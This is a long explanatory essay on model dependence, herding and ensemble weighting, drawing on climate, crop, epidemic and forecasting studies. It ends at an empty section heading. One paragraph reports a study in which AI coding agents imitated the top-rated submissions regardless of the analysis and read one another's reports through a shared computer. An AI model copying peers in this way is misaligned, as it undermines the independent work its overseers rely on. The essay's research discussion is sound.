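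Even three to four may be too high. If every pair has the same correlation, the eigenvalue formula becomes n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ²]. For 20 models and a correlation of 0.3, this gives 7.4, while the first formula gives 3. The results differ because the eigenvalue formula measures how varied the error patterns are, and the first formula measures how much averaging reduces the error. A claim that an ensemble contains "about eight" independent models therefore means little without the formula used and the quantity it measures.

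### Tracing the code

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, looked for dependence among models by tracing the ancestry of 167 of them, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP3, CMIP5 or CMIP6. They worked mainly from articles and documentation because few centers publish their code. They followed the atmospheric part of each model because differences in how models treat clouds cause most of the disagreement about climate sensitivity.

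The manuscript lists 14 families, each descended from one early model. The abstract of the 2023 version mentions 12 main families, but the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, a Canadian research center, gives 14 in its 2024 summary of the published paper. The number depends partly on judgment. The two largest families share an ancestor, but Kuma and colleagues separated them because they split in the 1980s and have both become large and diverse.

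The three largest families supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6. In CMIP5, the top three had supplied 52%. The big three of CMIP6 descend from models built at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and Britain's Hadley Centre. Anyone can download the American code, and many European centers have a license for the European one, whereas hardly anyone outside the Canadian and Russian centers uses theirs. A family can therefore grow because its code is easy to get, whether or not it is the best. (The imbalance is just as strong in energy modeling, where two models supply 49% of the IPCC's scenario database.)

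Kuma and colleagues tried several ways of correcting for this. Family weighting gives each family the same total weight and divides it equally among its members. Ancestry weighting also starts with equal families but divides the weight again at each branch of the tree, so a recent cluster of near-copies gets less. In the following example, model P has no relatives and a climate sensitivity of 3°C. Models Q, R and S form a second family with sensitivities of 4, 5 and 5°C, and R and S share a branch.

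| Weighting | P | Q | R | S | Average sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4.25 |
| By family | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 3.83 |
| By ancestry | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3.75 |

For the real models, the two methods gave very similar results. With equal weights, average sensitivity rose by 0.47°C from CMIP5 to CMIP6. Ancestry weighting cut this gap to 0.06°C in the 2022 manuscript. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, the effect is smaller in the published paper, where ancestry weighting lowers the CMIP6 average by about 0.25°C and hardly changes the CMIP5 average. That would leave almost half of the gap. The CMIP6 average falls when large families count for less because all six Hadley models, and about as many from the American family, have a high sensitivity.

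Better agreement between the two generations after weighting does not show that the weighting works. The generations need not agree, since modelers may have had good reasons to change the clouds in the newer models. The same weighting also widened the gap in the initial disturbance to the energy balance from doubled carbon dioxide, from 0.11 to 0.19 watts per square meter.

Related models do not always behave alike. In CMIP6, the sensitivities of the 17 American-family models and the 14 European-family models are scattered widely on both sides of the average. Each team tunes borrowed components to work with the rest of its own model, which can make the results depend heavily on the team, as in the wheat studies.

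A family tree also can't distinguish harmful sharing from harmless sharing. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019), a review of attempts to measure dependence, gives the example of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Sharing them doesn't make two models dependent in any troubling sense, because the equations are right. Sharing is a problem only for processes that observations don't adequately constrain, such as the formation of clouds too small for the model to resolve.

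### Judging dependence by results

Researchers who can't see the models' code can compare their output instead. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, used maps of average temperature and air pressure for 1905 to 2005. They left out regions where all models look much the same and regions where chance makes even runs of the same model differ. They then measured the distance between each pair of models as the typical difference between their maps. They grouped models into a family if the models were closer to one another than to any outsider and the typical distance between them was below a threshold, which the researchers admit is subjective.

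By this measure, the 37 models from CMIP6 form 19 groups and the 29 from CMIP5 form 20, counting a model without relatives as a group. CMIP6 had almost three times as many simulations (218 against 75) but no more independent models. Merrifield and colleagues then drew one model at random from each group, so that every group counted equally, and repeated the draw 10,000 times. The median sensitivity in CMIP6 fell by 0.43°C to 3.44°C, and the gap between the two generations' medians shrank by more than 60%. The top of the range stayed at about 5.4°C because two of the most sensitive models have no close relatives and so were in every draw.

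The groups don't always match the family trees. Two French centers' models were grouped together although their atmospheric code is different, perhaps because the centers collaborate or use similar ocean models. Two Japanese models have the same atmospheric component, yet their maps differ more than those of most unrelated pairs. The maps can't show whether the French models share a dependence that the code search missed or are separate models that happen to look alike.

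Abramowitz and colleagues raise the more basic objection that good models should resemble one another. If two models are similar because both are close to the truth, a method that marks them down for similarity penalizes them for being accurate. Merrifield and colleagues reduce this risk by using absolute temperature and pressure, which modelers have rarely tried to match closely because most studies look at changes from a baseline. This approach will stop working if modelers start tuning their models to match those absolute values.

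Correlating the models' errors, as Pennell and Reichler did, avoids this problem, because two models that match the observations have no large errors to share. But chance can make unrelated models look related. Suppose that the real climate and two perfect models each fluctuate randomly around the same trend, with variance v. Each model's "error" is its own fluctuation minus the real one, with variance 2v. The real fluctuation is in both errors, so their covariance is v and their correlation is v/(2v), or 0.5. With that correlation, the formula never counts more than two independent models, however many there are. That limit is correct for predicting the actual weather, since averaging models can't remove the real world's own fluctuations, but it isn't evidence that any team copied another. Long averages reduce this effect, although some natural fluctuations may last longer than the records.

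All these measures also depend on the question. Two models with the same ocean and different atmospheres could be nearly independent for rainfall over land but nearly duplicates for deep ocean currents. Abramowitz and colleagues conclude that dependence isn't a general property of an ensemble, and they discourage any weighting that hasn't passed a test on data not used to choose the weights.

One such test treats a model as the truth. The analyst removes one model from the ensemble, weights the others by comparing them with its simulated past, and checks whether the weighted average predicts its simulated future better than the plain average does. The analyst repeats this for each model. Near-copies of the "true" model must be removed beforehand, or the method will succeed simply by giving them the most weight. Passing the test is necessary but doesn't prove much, because the model standing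 in for the real climate has the same flaws as the models used to predict it.

For users who need a simple rule, Abramowitz and colleagues recommend one model per institution, with two exceptions. Users should drop copies that another institution has submitted under a new name, and keep several models from one institution if they really differ. The first exception is important because so many institutions now build on the American code. Without this exception, that family of models would be counted once for each institution using the code.

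### When agreement is evidence

Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, searched six leading climate journals and found 118 articles since 1990 that relied on agreement among models for confidence in a result. They found no discussion in the field of how independent the models have to be for their agreement to justify that confidence.

Agreement among models is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a model is twice as likely to project drying for a region that will become drier as for one that won't. If the odds of drying start out even, one projection of drying raises them to 2 to 1. Three such projections raise them to 8 to 1 if the models' errors are independent, but only to 2 to 1 if the models are copies of one another.

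Much of the dispute comes from loose use of the word "independent". Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, argue that any discussion has to start from a clear definition, and they propose the statistical one, in which A and B are independent if learning B doesn't change the probability of A. Taken literally, this means no good models are independent, because each is an attempt to represent the same climate and one result is a fair guide to the next. The calculation above requires only a weaker condition, which is that someone who already knew the truth could learn nothing about one model's error from another's.

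Pirtle and colleagues take their standard from the biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every model contains simplifications that its builders know to be false. If models with different simplifications give the same answer, the answer probably doesn't depend on any of them. On this account, if ten models combine the same atmosphere code with ten different ocean codes and agree, that is good evidence that the choice of ocean code hardly matters, but no evidence that the atmosphere code is right. Pirtle and colleagues therefore object to measuring independence by output alone, since agreement is most impressive when models reach the same result through conflicting causes.

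Jebeile and Crucifix (2020), in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science*, ask what an ensemble is a sample of. One answer is the set of possible combinations of model parts, such as an ocean module, an atmosphere module and a formula for clouds. Statisticians could then list the combinations and draw a proper sample from them. In practice, good modules often give poor results when first joined, and a team needs months of testing and tuning to make the whole model acceptable. No algorithm can do this work in advance, because the teams disagree, with good reason, about which observations a model must match.

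The other answer is that a model is the record of a team's decisions, so an ensemble is a sample of expert judgments. The philosopher Wendy Parker has compared such an ensemble to a jury. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time when they decide independently, but only 70% of the time when two of them follow the third.

On this second view, a team that borrows code may still contribute a separate judgment. If it tests several cloud formulas and picks a rival's because it works best, that choice counts in the formula's favor, whereas taking the formula because it was free would not. Kuma and colleagues accept that their method can give less weight to a model whose builders chose its parent for its quality. But the second team's judgment only partly justifies counting both models. Its tests make it less likely that the formula is bad, but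 if the formula is bad, both models are wrong in the same way.

Jebeile and Crucifix suggest choosing models that rest on contradictory but equally respectable ideas. For example, if modelers consider three numerical methods equally valid, the ensemble should include all three. Organizers who have to accept whoever volunteers can at least ask each team which code and data it borrowed, and why, and publish results for each family of related models as well as for the whole ensemble. This will not identify teams that share no code but have moved their results closer together after seeing one another's.

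## Detecting and preventing herding among teams

Suppose the four wheat teams meet after their first round, in which they projected yield losses of 4%, 8%, 12% and 16%. A month later they submit revised projections of 8%, 9%, 11% and 12%. The projections may have converged because a new field trial ruled out the smallest and largest losses, or because team A had loaded the wrong weather file and team D had mistyped a sowing date. Or A and D may have learned nothing new and just didn't want to explain why they were so far from everyone else.

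Only the last case is herding, in which teams move their results toward one another's, or toward an accepted value, for reasons other than evidence. Herding needn't be dishonest or even conscious. For example, the true loss might be 13% when most agronomists expect 10%. A team whose model correctly gives 13% may then look for a mistake, while a team whose bug lowers its result to 10% sees no reason to check.

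A team can have a good reason to move toward other teams' results, because those results are some evidence. If three competent groups disagree with team A, team A may well be wrong, and moving toward them can improve its own projection. But the ensemble already contains those three results, so team A adds nothing to it by copying them.

### Where herding can start

Herding can begin before teams submit any results. Teams usually know what others have published when they tune their models. In a long-running project such as CMIP, they also know what every earlier round produced. At project meetings, organizers often show all the preliminary results on one graph, and a team whose results differ from the rest has to explain why.

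Letting teams resubmit results risks herding if organizers ask only the outliers to check their work. The organizers of the snow comparison handled this fairly well because they looked for results that made no physical sense, and a model can fail that test even when its results are close to the others.

### Tuning toward an expected climate

Climate modelers know how much the world warmed in the 20th century before they run their models, so reproducing that warming is a weak test. Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that total forcing, the net human disturbance to the planet's energy balance, differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models. Models with higher climate sensitivity tended to have smaller forcing. Much of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, fine particles that cool the planet by an uncertain amount.

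These differences can offset each other. Suppose model A warms by 0.5°C per watt per square meter of forcing and has a past forcing of 2 watts, while model B warms by 1°C per watt and has a past forcing of 1 watt. If we ignore the ocean's delay, both reproduce 1°C of past warming. Another 4 watts, roughly the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, warms A by 2°C and B by 4°C.

The pairing of high climate sensitivities with small forcings across models isn't proof of herding. Observed warming is real evidence, and any team that keeps only the combinations that fit it will tend to produce this pairing. But it is a mistake to then cite the fit as independent confirmation of the models. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) cites later work that found fewer signs of this compensation in newer simulations. It also cites a survey of 23 modeling centers, in which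 35% called 20th-century warming an important target during development and 30% said they didn't consider it at all.

Mauritsen and Roeckner's paper is an unusually frank account of tuning at one center, the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg. After the institute contributed to CMIP5, its scientists found programming errors in the model's treatment of energy and clouds. The model's sensitivity was an unremarkable 3.5°C with the errors and about 7°C after they were corrected.

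The scientists didn't want to put the errors back, and they knew that even the old version had warmed more than the real world. They decided to tune the sensitivity down to about 3°C. When this proved difficult, they discussed rejecting anything above 4°C, and they suppose they would also have rejected anything below 2°C.

Measuring sensitivity in the full model takes weeks or months, so they used the method from Cess's cloud comparison. They ran the atmosphere alone, once with observed sea temperatures and once with the sea 4°C warmer, and calculated how much more heat the planet lost per degree of warming. If λ is that heat loss, then

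new sensitivity ≈ 3.5°C × λ(old) / λ(new)

In the corrected model, the feedback parameter λ was about half its old value, which implies a climate sensitivity of 7°C. Each estimate of sensitivity took one night. Increasing the mixing between shallow clouds and the surrounding air lowered the sensitivity most. Later changes raised it back to nearly 5°C, and some of the attempts to lower it made the sea ice too thin or tropical land too dry. The final version had a sensitivity of about 2.8°C.

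The scientists had good evidence against a sensitivity of 7°C. In a simplified version of the model, it produced about 0.5°C more warming than observed. More than doubling the aerosol cooling corrected the total warming but made the 1960s to the early 2000s too cold. They had weaker grounds for choosing 3°C. Mauritsen and Roeckner say the choice reflected the group's collective experience in 2014 and no deep analysis, although their later calculations suggest that 2°C or 4°C would have matched the past only marginally well. Because they published this, readers know not to treat the model's excellent fit to past warming as confirmation, or its sensitivity of 2.8°C as independent evidence for 3°C.

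Other centers may have done the same without saying so. Mauritsen and Roeckner calculated how sensitivities would be distributed if the processes behind them varied randomly from model to model. The calculated distribution has a long tail of high values. The CMIP3 and CMIP5 models fit it reasonably well but lack the tail. Centers may have discarded high-sensitivity models, or there may have been too few models to fill the tail.

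Developers had an accepted range to compare their models with. Scientific assessments put climate sensitivity at 1.5 to 4.5°C in 1979 and kept that range for two decades while the science behind it changed a great deal. Lahn's chapter on boundary objects describes a 1998 study of this by Van der Sluijs and colleagues, who treated climate sensitivity as a particularly stable boundary object, an idea that scientists and policymakers can share even though they use it differently. A range can stay the same because the evidence isn't good enough to narrow it, so its stability doesn't show that modelers herded. But the Hamburg group's limits of 2 and 4°C do fall inside it. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues worried that policymakers become anchored to consensus numbers and may not hear about the extreme possibilities that a consensus leaves out.

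The best evidence against strong herding is that centers submitted several CMIP6 models with higher sensitivities than any in CMIP5, even though some of these models warm too fast to match recent observations. Mauritsen and Roeckner point to evidence that many centers had made similar changes to how their models simulate clouds outside the tropics. The high values are therefore not independent of one another, but centers determined to stay near 3°C would have tuned their models to avoid them. Expectations probably narrowed the range of sensitivities in earlier models somewhat without determining the results.

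### Seeing other people's estimates

It is hard to tell from a finished climate model why its builders stopped adjusting it when they did, but an experiment can control what people see of each other's answers. For *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich, in 12 groups of 12. Each student answered six factual questions five times each, such as how many murders were recorded in Switzerland in 2006. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual answers for two others, and nothing for the other two. They earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, and more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with each other.

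When students saw nothing, their answers hardly converged. When they saw the average or the individual answers, the diversity of the group fell sharply, but its collective error did not fall significantly. (The researchers measured that error with the geometric mean, because a few enormous guesses distort an ordinary average. For the murder question, the true number was 198, the ordinary average of the first answers was 838 and the geometric mean was 174.)

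Lorenz and colleagues also sorted the 12 answers and scored how central the true value was, from 6 if it lay between the middle two to 0 if it lay outside the range. Seeing other people's answers lowered the score by about one, yet the students became more confident.

An identity that holds for any set of estimates explains how this can happen:

average squared error of the individuals = squared error of their average + variance

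Here it is for the wheat teams, if the true loss is 13%:

| | First round | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Projected losses | 4, 8, 12, 16% | 8, 9, 11, 12% |
| Squared error of the average | 9 | 9 |
| Variance | 20 | 2.5 |
| Average squared error of the teams | 29 | 11.5 |

Individual teams are closer to the truth on the whole, but their average is still 10%, and the truth now lies outside their range.

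The first dispute over the experiment was about this difference. Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the students' own answers had improved. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, replied that the answers had to improve, because diversity had fallen while the collective error stayed the same. Both sides are right about the data. Someone who will use only one team's model benefits from this kind of convergence. But the organizer of a comparison wants a good average and a range that reflects the real uncertainty, and this convergence narrows the range without improving the average.

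Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, got better results by letting people talk. They gave groups of 8 to 10 students 90 seconds to discuss each question online. The second estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions, while students who worked alone didn't improve on any. The researchers suspect that seeing only numbers was not enough in Zurich and that people need to hear reasons. This is plausible, and it supports letting modelers discuss their methods. But the 75% refers to individuals' errors, and the spread of estimates fell on more than 80% of the questions, so part of the gain may come from convergence alone.

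Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants to find out why studies of social influence conflict. When a few first estimates were far too high, the group's average tended to improve if some people had more influence than others, because discussion pulled those estimates toward the rest. When first estimates were spread more evenly, unequal influence tended to make the average worse. Becker and Brackbill report that social influence reliably improves a group's accuracy in networks where nobody dominates. A meeting will therefore help when one team has confused tons with kilograms, but it is riskier when the models are sound, especially if everyone defers to the most famous group.

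Experiments have found that groups often do better when everyone votes independently first and then revises. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, tested what happens without the independent vote. Participants answered two-option questions one after another, and some could see how many earlier participants had chosen each option. The paper's appendix reports how often the majority was right on 25 of the questions. In one session, the majority was right on 17 when people saw earlier answers and 24 when they didn't; in another, the

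counts were 21 and 22. Independent answers did better in every session except one, which was a tie. In a larger online experiment, described in EUI's *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), early mistakes on a difficult question persisted even after 100 people had answered. Modeling teams that publish one after another are in much the same position as the participants who saw earlier answers.

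### Evidence from professionals

A modeler may have spent ten years on one set of equations, and so have more to defend than a student guessing crime statistics. In Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues' *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), 164 teams of finance researchers tested the same six hypotheses on the same trading data, then revised their work in stages with feedback from 34 evaluators. The distance between the upper and lower quartiles of their estimates fell by 47% over the four stages, though no single stage had a statistically significant effect. Because nobody knows the right answers, it is unclear whether the teams learned from the evaluators or merely converged without becoming more accurate.

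Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, repeated the design with 150 AI coding agents and measured the effect of each kind of feedback. Written reviews left the spread essentially unchanged. After the agents saw the five highest-rated papers, the spread shrank by 80–99% among agents using the measures the group converged on. Of 87 agents that had measured market efficiency in one way, 62 switched to the method in the top papers. Gao and Xiao call this imitation because agents switched whether or not the analysis justified it. On two hypotheses, however, the agents adopted new methods inconsistently and the overall spread grew. AI agents may copy examples more readily than people do, but an organizer should still be more wary of circulating a "best" submission than of circulating criticism.

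Analysts' forecasts of company earnings are useful to study because the outcomes arrive every few months. *Experts' earning forecasts* divides the size of analysts' errors by the spread among their forecasts. The ratio was about 10 for large American companies in the S&P index and about 7 for companies in the European Union. *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) says that error and spread should be about equal if forecasters are independent, and takes the gap as a sign that analysts imitate one another.

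A high ratio doesn't prove that analysts copy each other. If the errors of any two analysts have a correlation of ρ, the ratio is 1/√(1 − ρ), so a ratio of 10 means a correlation of 0.99. Copying could produce this, but so could an unforeseen recession that made every forecast too high. The spread also narrows as the announcement approaches, as it would if analysts were getting better information. Some analysts have a reason to differ from the consensus, since share prices react more strongly to forecasts that do, and about 10% of analysts seem to exaggerate how much they differ from it.

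### Tests an organizer can run

The most informative test compares the first submissions with the final ones once the true values are known. If the spread and the error of the average both fall, the teams probably learned something or fixed mistakes. If only the spread falls, the ensemble has become overconfident. The wheat teams' common calibration procedure had this effect although no team was copying another, so the test can detect overconfidence but can't show whether copying caused it.

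Projections for 2100 can't be checked yet, but organizers can withhold some past measurements and test the models against them. Following Lorenz and colleagues, they can also choose at random which teams see the others' results. If only those teams' projections converge, and their errors on the withheld measurements don't fall, herding is the likely explanation.

A second test counts how often the outcome falls outside the range of the teams' results. If the outcome behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as n teams' results, it will be the highest or lowest with probability 2/(n + 1). With nine teams, that is 20%, or about 4 outcomes in 20. Ten or more out of 20 would happen by chance only about 3 times in 1,000 if the outcomes were independent, but outcomes from the same season or the same recession are not. Shared code and data also make outcomes fall outside the range more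 often, so it helps to do the count for both the first and final submissions. If 4 outcomes lie outside the range of the first submissions and 10 lie outside the range of the final ones, the revisions caused the increase.

One test can separate herding from shared surprises in forecasts. Among forecasts above the average of those already published, it measures how often the outcome exceeded the forecast. Among those below the average, it measures how often the outcome fell below the forecast. If forecasters report their honest median estimates, both shares should be about half. If they shade their numbers toward the average, both shares will exceed half. An unexpected recession raises one share and lowers the other, so the mean of the two stays near half. Epidemic hubs could run this test within a season.

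### Remedies and their costs

Sealing first submissions is the easiest protection against herding, and Frey and van de Rijt's experiment strongly supports it. But teams must actually be unable to see one another's results. In a trial run, Gao and Xiao's agents could read one another's reports on a shared computer, and the researchers had to isolate them. Lorenz and colleagues also found that first answers were less diverse when students knew that others would see them, perhaps because nobody wanted to look foolish. Promising to publish first submissions without team names should help. Some sealed results will contain silly errors, so readers need to know why the first and final versions differ. Sealing also doesn't prevent teams from herding toward values they already know from the literature.

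Releasing all teams' results at the same time keeps the fastest team from setting the standard for the rest. This works well for weekly forecasts with a common deadline. In climate modeling, centers finish their runs months or years apart, and holding back the early results would delay everyone who studies climate impacts. A compromise is to withhold only the headline numbers, such as climate sensitivity, until a set date.

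The written record of each revision should state whether the team had new evidence, found an error, or neither. Ideally it also covers tuning, including which results the team rejected and why. Mauritsen and Roeckner published notes on the settings and result of each tuning experiment. Keeping such records takes staff time, and a team may leave an embarrassing bug unfixed if fixing it means having to report it. But the record can also show which teams resisted changing their answers after seeing the group's, and *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using that resistance to get better collective estimates.

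Organizers need to give outliers some protection. A good rule is to exclude or question a result only for a documented error or a conflict with observations, not merely because it is far from the others. The Hamburg model is a further reason to check ordinary results too, since its programming errors had produced an ordinary sensitivity. Another protection is the Delphi method, an older procedure for groups of experts. A moderator circulates everyone's estimates and reasons without names, and the experts then revise in private. Gürçay and colleagues describe its record as good, but modelers can often recognize one another's work from the results, so anonymity will be imperfect.

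Protecting outliers means that some wrong models will stay in the ensemble longer than they should. Testing outliers is better than waiting for them to disappear. Mauritsen and Roeckner suggest deliberately building versions of a model with extreme sensitivities and comparing them with temperature records and evidence from past climates. A center in Hamburg's position could also submit its 7°C version, clearly labeled, so that other researchers can see where it fails.

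## Combining the teams' projections

If a center submitted a climate model with a sensitivity of 7°C, whoever combined the results would have to decide how much weight to give it. The simplest rule is to weight every model equally and take the average. This is better than it looks, although some climate scientists now argue against it.

### Why an average can beat most of its members

The identity that explained the students' estimates can be rearranged:

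squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

Suppose the true value is 100 and three teams forecast 80, 110 and 140. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The average forecast is 110, and the individual forecasts differ from it by 30, 0 and 30, so their variance is 600. Subtracting this variance from the average squared error gives 700 − 600 = 100, which is the squared error of the average forecast, since 110 is 10 away from the true value. The average forecast is closer to the true value than two of the teams' forecasts and as close as the third.

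To see why this always works, we can split each team's error into its forecast's distance from the average forecast and the average forecast's error. For the first team, −20 = −30 + 10. Squaring the sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The distances from an average always add up to zero, so the products cancel when we average over the teams, leaving the variance plus the squared error of the average forecast.

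A variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the average forecast can't exceed the teams' average squared error. Someone who can't tell which team is best should therefore prefer the average forecast to that of a team picked at random, though the best team may still do better. More disagreement doesn't necessarily improve the average forecast. If a fourth team forecasts 200, the variance rises from 600 to 1,969, but the teams' average squared error rises more, from 700 to 3,025, so the squared error of the average forecast rises from 100 to 1,056.

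Now suppose the original three teams all rely on data that make their forecasts 50 too high, so they forecast 130, 160 and 190. The variance is still 600, but the teams' average squared error is 4,200, so the squared error of the average forecast is 3,600, a miss of 60. Averaging removes the same 600 as before, but it can't remove the rest because all three forecasts are too high and their errors don't offset each other. The team that forecast 130 is now much closer to the true value than the average is.

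### Averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

Many teams submit a whole probability distribution instead of one number, and there are two common ways to average distributions. A linear opinion pool averages probabilities:

F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)

Here Fᵢ(x) is the probability that model i gives to an outcome of x or less, and wᵢ is the model's weight. The weights add up to 1. The other method, quantile averaging, averages values:

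Q(p) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(p)

According to model i, the outcome has probability p of being at most Qᵢ(p). If two models' 90% quantiles are 113 and 213, the combined 90% quantile is their average, 163.

Suppose two models forecast the number of hospital patients at the peak of an epidemic. Both forecasts are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 10, but one is centered on 100 and the other on 200. The variance of the linear pool is the average of the two variances plus the variance of the two centers, or 100 + 2,500 = 2,600, so the pool's standard deviation is about 51. The quantile average is a normal distribution centered on 150, and its standard deviation is still 10.

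| | Linear pool | Quantile average |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 150 | 150 |
| Standard deviation | 51 | 10 |
| Chance of 130 to 170 patients | 0.1% | 95% |
| Chance of more than 190 patients | 42% | 0.003% |

A hospital with 190 beds would prepare for a shortage if it used the pool but not if it used the quantile average, although both combine the same two forecasts.

Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that the choice between the linear pool and quantile averaging should depend on why the models differ. If the models represent different ways the world might work, their disagreement is real uncertainty, and the linear pool keeps it. If each model is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, the disagreement is like sampling error, and quantile averaging removes it.

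They tested this with four versions of a simple epidemic model in a population of 1,000. Two versions assumed that immunity lasts and two that it wanes. Total cases in a year depended heavily on this assumption, because waning immunity can let the disease persist and infect people again. The linear pool had one peak at 500 to 1,000 cases and another at 1,500 to 2,000. The quantile average put its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that neither assumption produces. The pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes.

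Waning hardly mattered for the worst week of the epidemic, which came before people lost their immunity. The models differed mainly in how fast the disease spread. Quantile averaging scored better on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true rate of spread was the average of the models' rates. Howerton and colleagues generated the "true" outcomes with the same kind of model, so the test shows that each method works when its assumption holds, but not which assumption holds in a real epidemic.

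I would not trust the quantile average in the hospital example. If both models' stated uncertainties were right and their errors were independent, the difference between their centers would have a standard deviation of about 14. The actual gap of 100 is about seven times that, so at least one team has badly underestimated its uncertainty.

Pooling has the opposite weakness. Even if each forecast is well calibrated, so that, for example, outcomes given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, a linear pool of forecasts that differ is too wide. For this reason, *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) averages quantiles after calibrating each weather forecast. But if the forecasts are too narrow, their quantile average can be too narrow as well. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a method between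 pooling and quantile averaging, with an adjustable angle that determines how close the result is to each.

The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub makes three ensembles from the same submissions, as *Ensemble2* (Bay, St-Onge and colleagues, 2024) describes. One takes the median of the teams' values at each quantile, another is a linear pool, and the third is a linear pool that leaves out the highest and lowest submissions at each point. Officials don't need to settle which ensemble is best if all three lead to the same decision.

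### Why trained weights often gain little

Howerton and colleagues call equal weights surprisingly robust in many applications, even though it seems wasteful to give a good model and a poor one the same weight. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) likewise describes the equally weighted linear pool as hard to beat in practice.

Suppose two models have independent errors, with a variance of 100 for model A and 150 for model B. The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, which gives A 60% and B 40%. The weighted average then has an error variance of 0.6² × 100 + 0.4² × 150 = 60. With equal weights it is 62.5, so even knowing the models' error variances exactly reduces the error variance of the average by only 4%.

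In practice, an analyst has to estimate the variances from past forecasts. With ten past errors per model and normally distributed errors, B will look better than A about 27% of the time. The estimated weights will beat equal weights only about half the time, and their error variance will average about 65, which is worse than with equal weights. Estimating weights is worthwhile when the models differ a lot or have long records. If B's variance were 900, the best weights would reduce the error variance from 250 with equal weights to 90, and ten past errors would usually be enough to tell which model was better.

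Long-range projections have no such record, so analysts usually judge the models by how well they reproduce the past. The IPCC selected climate models this way to project Arctic sea ice in its fifth assessment. Later work showed that natural fluctuations had distorted the comparison, which made the selection questionable. The IPCC's sixth assessment report (2021) concludes that no universal, robust method of weighting climate models exists and that experts have to use their judgment. Analysts can also weight models by independence, to avoid counting shared code several times, but this doesn't identify the accurate models.

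Medians and trimming don't require a record of each team's past accuracy. If the team that meant to forecast 140 types 1,400 by mistake, the average of the three forecasts jumps from 110 to 530, while the median stays at 110. Trimming is milder and drops only the most extreme values. When Howerton and colleagues added a model with an unusually high rate of spread, the trimmed pool beat the untrimmed one on 69% of outcomes for the worst week. But they had placed the outlier outside the range of the simulated truths, so trimming it couldn't remove a model that was right. With real models, nobody knows in advance whether an outlier is wrong, so trimming protects well against typing errors but can also remove the forecast of the only team that noticed a danger.

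### Models that run hot

For many years the IPCC mostly weighted all climate models equally. To allow for errors that the models share, it judged that the range covering 90% of them had only about a 66% chance of containing the true value. Critics called equal weighting "model democracy", but nobody had found a generally better method, and the models' range of climate sensitivity was close to the range that other evidence supported.

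Of the CMIP6 models, 18% have a climate sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% are more sensitive than any CMIP5 model. Meanwhile, the IPCC had used temperature records, past climates and the physics of clouds to narrow its likely range for sensitivity to 2.5–4°C. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues called this the "hot model" problem in *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, and explained their proposal in Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022). They objected that so many hot models raised the average, and that studies of heatwaves, crops and disease kept using it. They did not object to building hot models, which are useful for studying unlikely but severe warming.

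The IPCC's sixth assessment corrected its projections of global temperature in several steps. It took three studies that had used observed warming to narrow the models' range, and averaged their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. It then ran a simple two-layer climate model with its own assessed range of sensitivity, and averaged those quantiles with the first set, giving each half the weight. This is quantile averaging, and it suits the purpose, because the studies were estimating the same thing from much the same data. The results for 2081–2100, in °C above 1850–1900, are below, with 5–95% ranges in brackets:

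| Scenario | All CMIP6 models, equal weights | IPCC's assessed warming |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-2.6 | 2.0 (1.3–2.8) | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |
| SSP2-4.5 | 2.9 (2.1–4.0) | 2.7 (2.1–3.5) |
| SSP3-7.0 | 3.9 (2.8–5.5) | 3.6 (2.8–4.6) |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.8 (3.6–6.5) | 4.4 (3.3–5.7) |

The correction mostly lowers the top of each range. But it covers only global temperature, and someone planning a city's flood defenses needs projections of local rainfall, which only the full models provide.

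Hausfather and colleagues proposed a screen that anyone can apply, averaging only the models with a transient climate response (TCR) between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the IPCC's likely range. TCR is the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The screen drops 40% of the models, and the average of the rest closely reproduces the IPCC's assessed warming. Screening on climate sensitivity instead works about as well but drops 60%.

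### Objections to the screen

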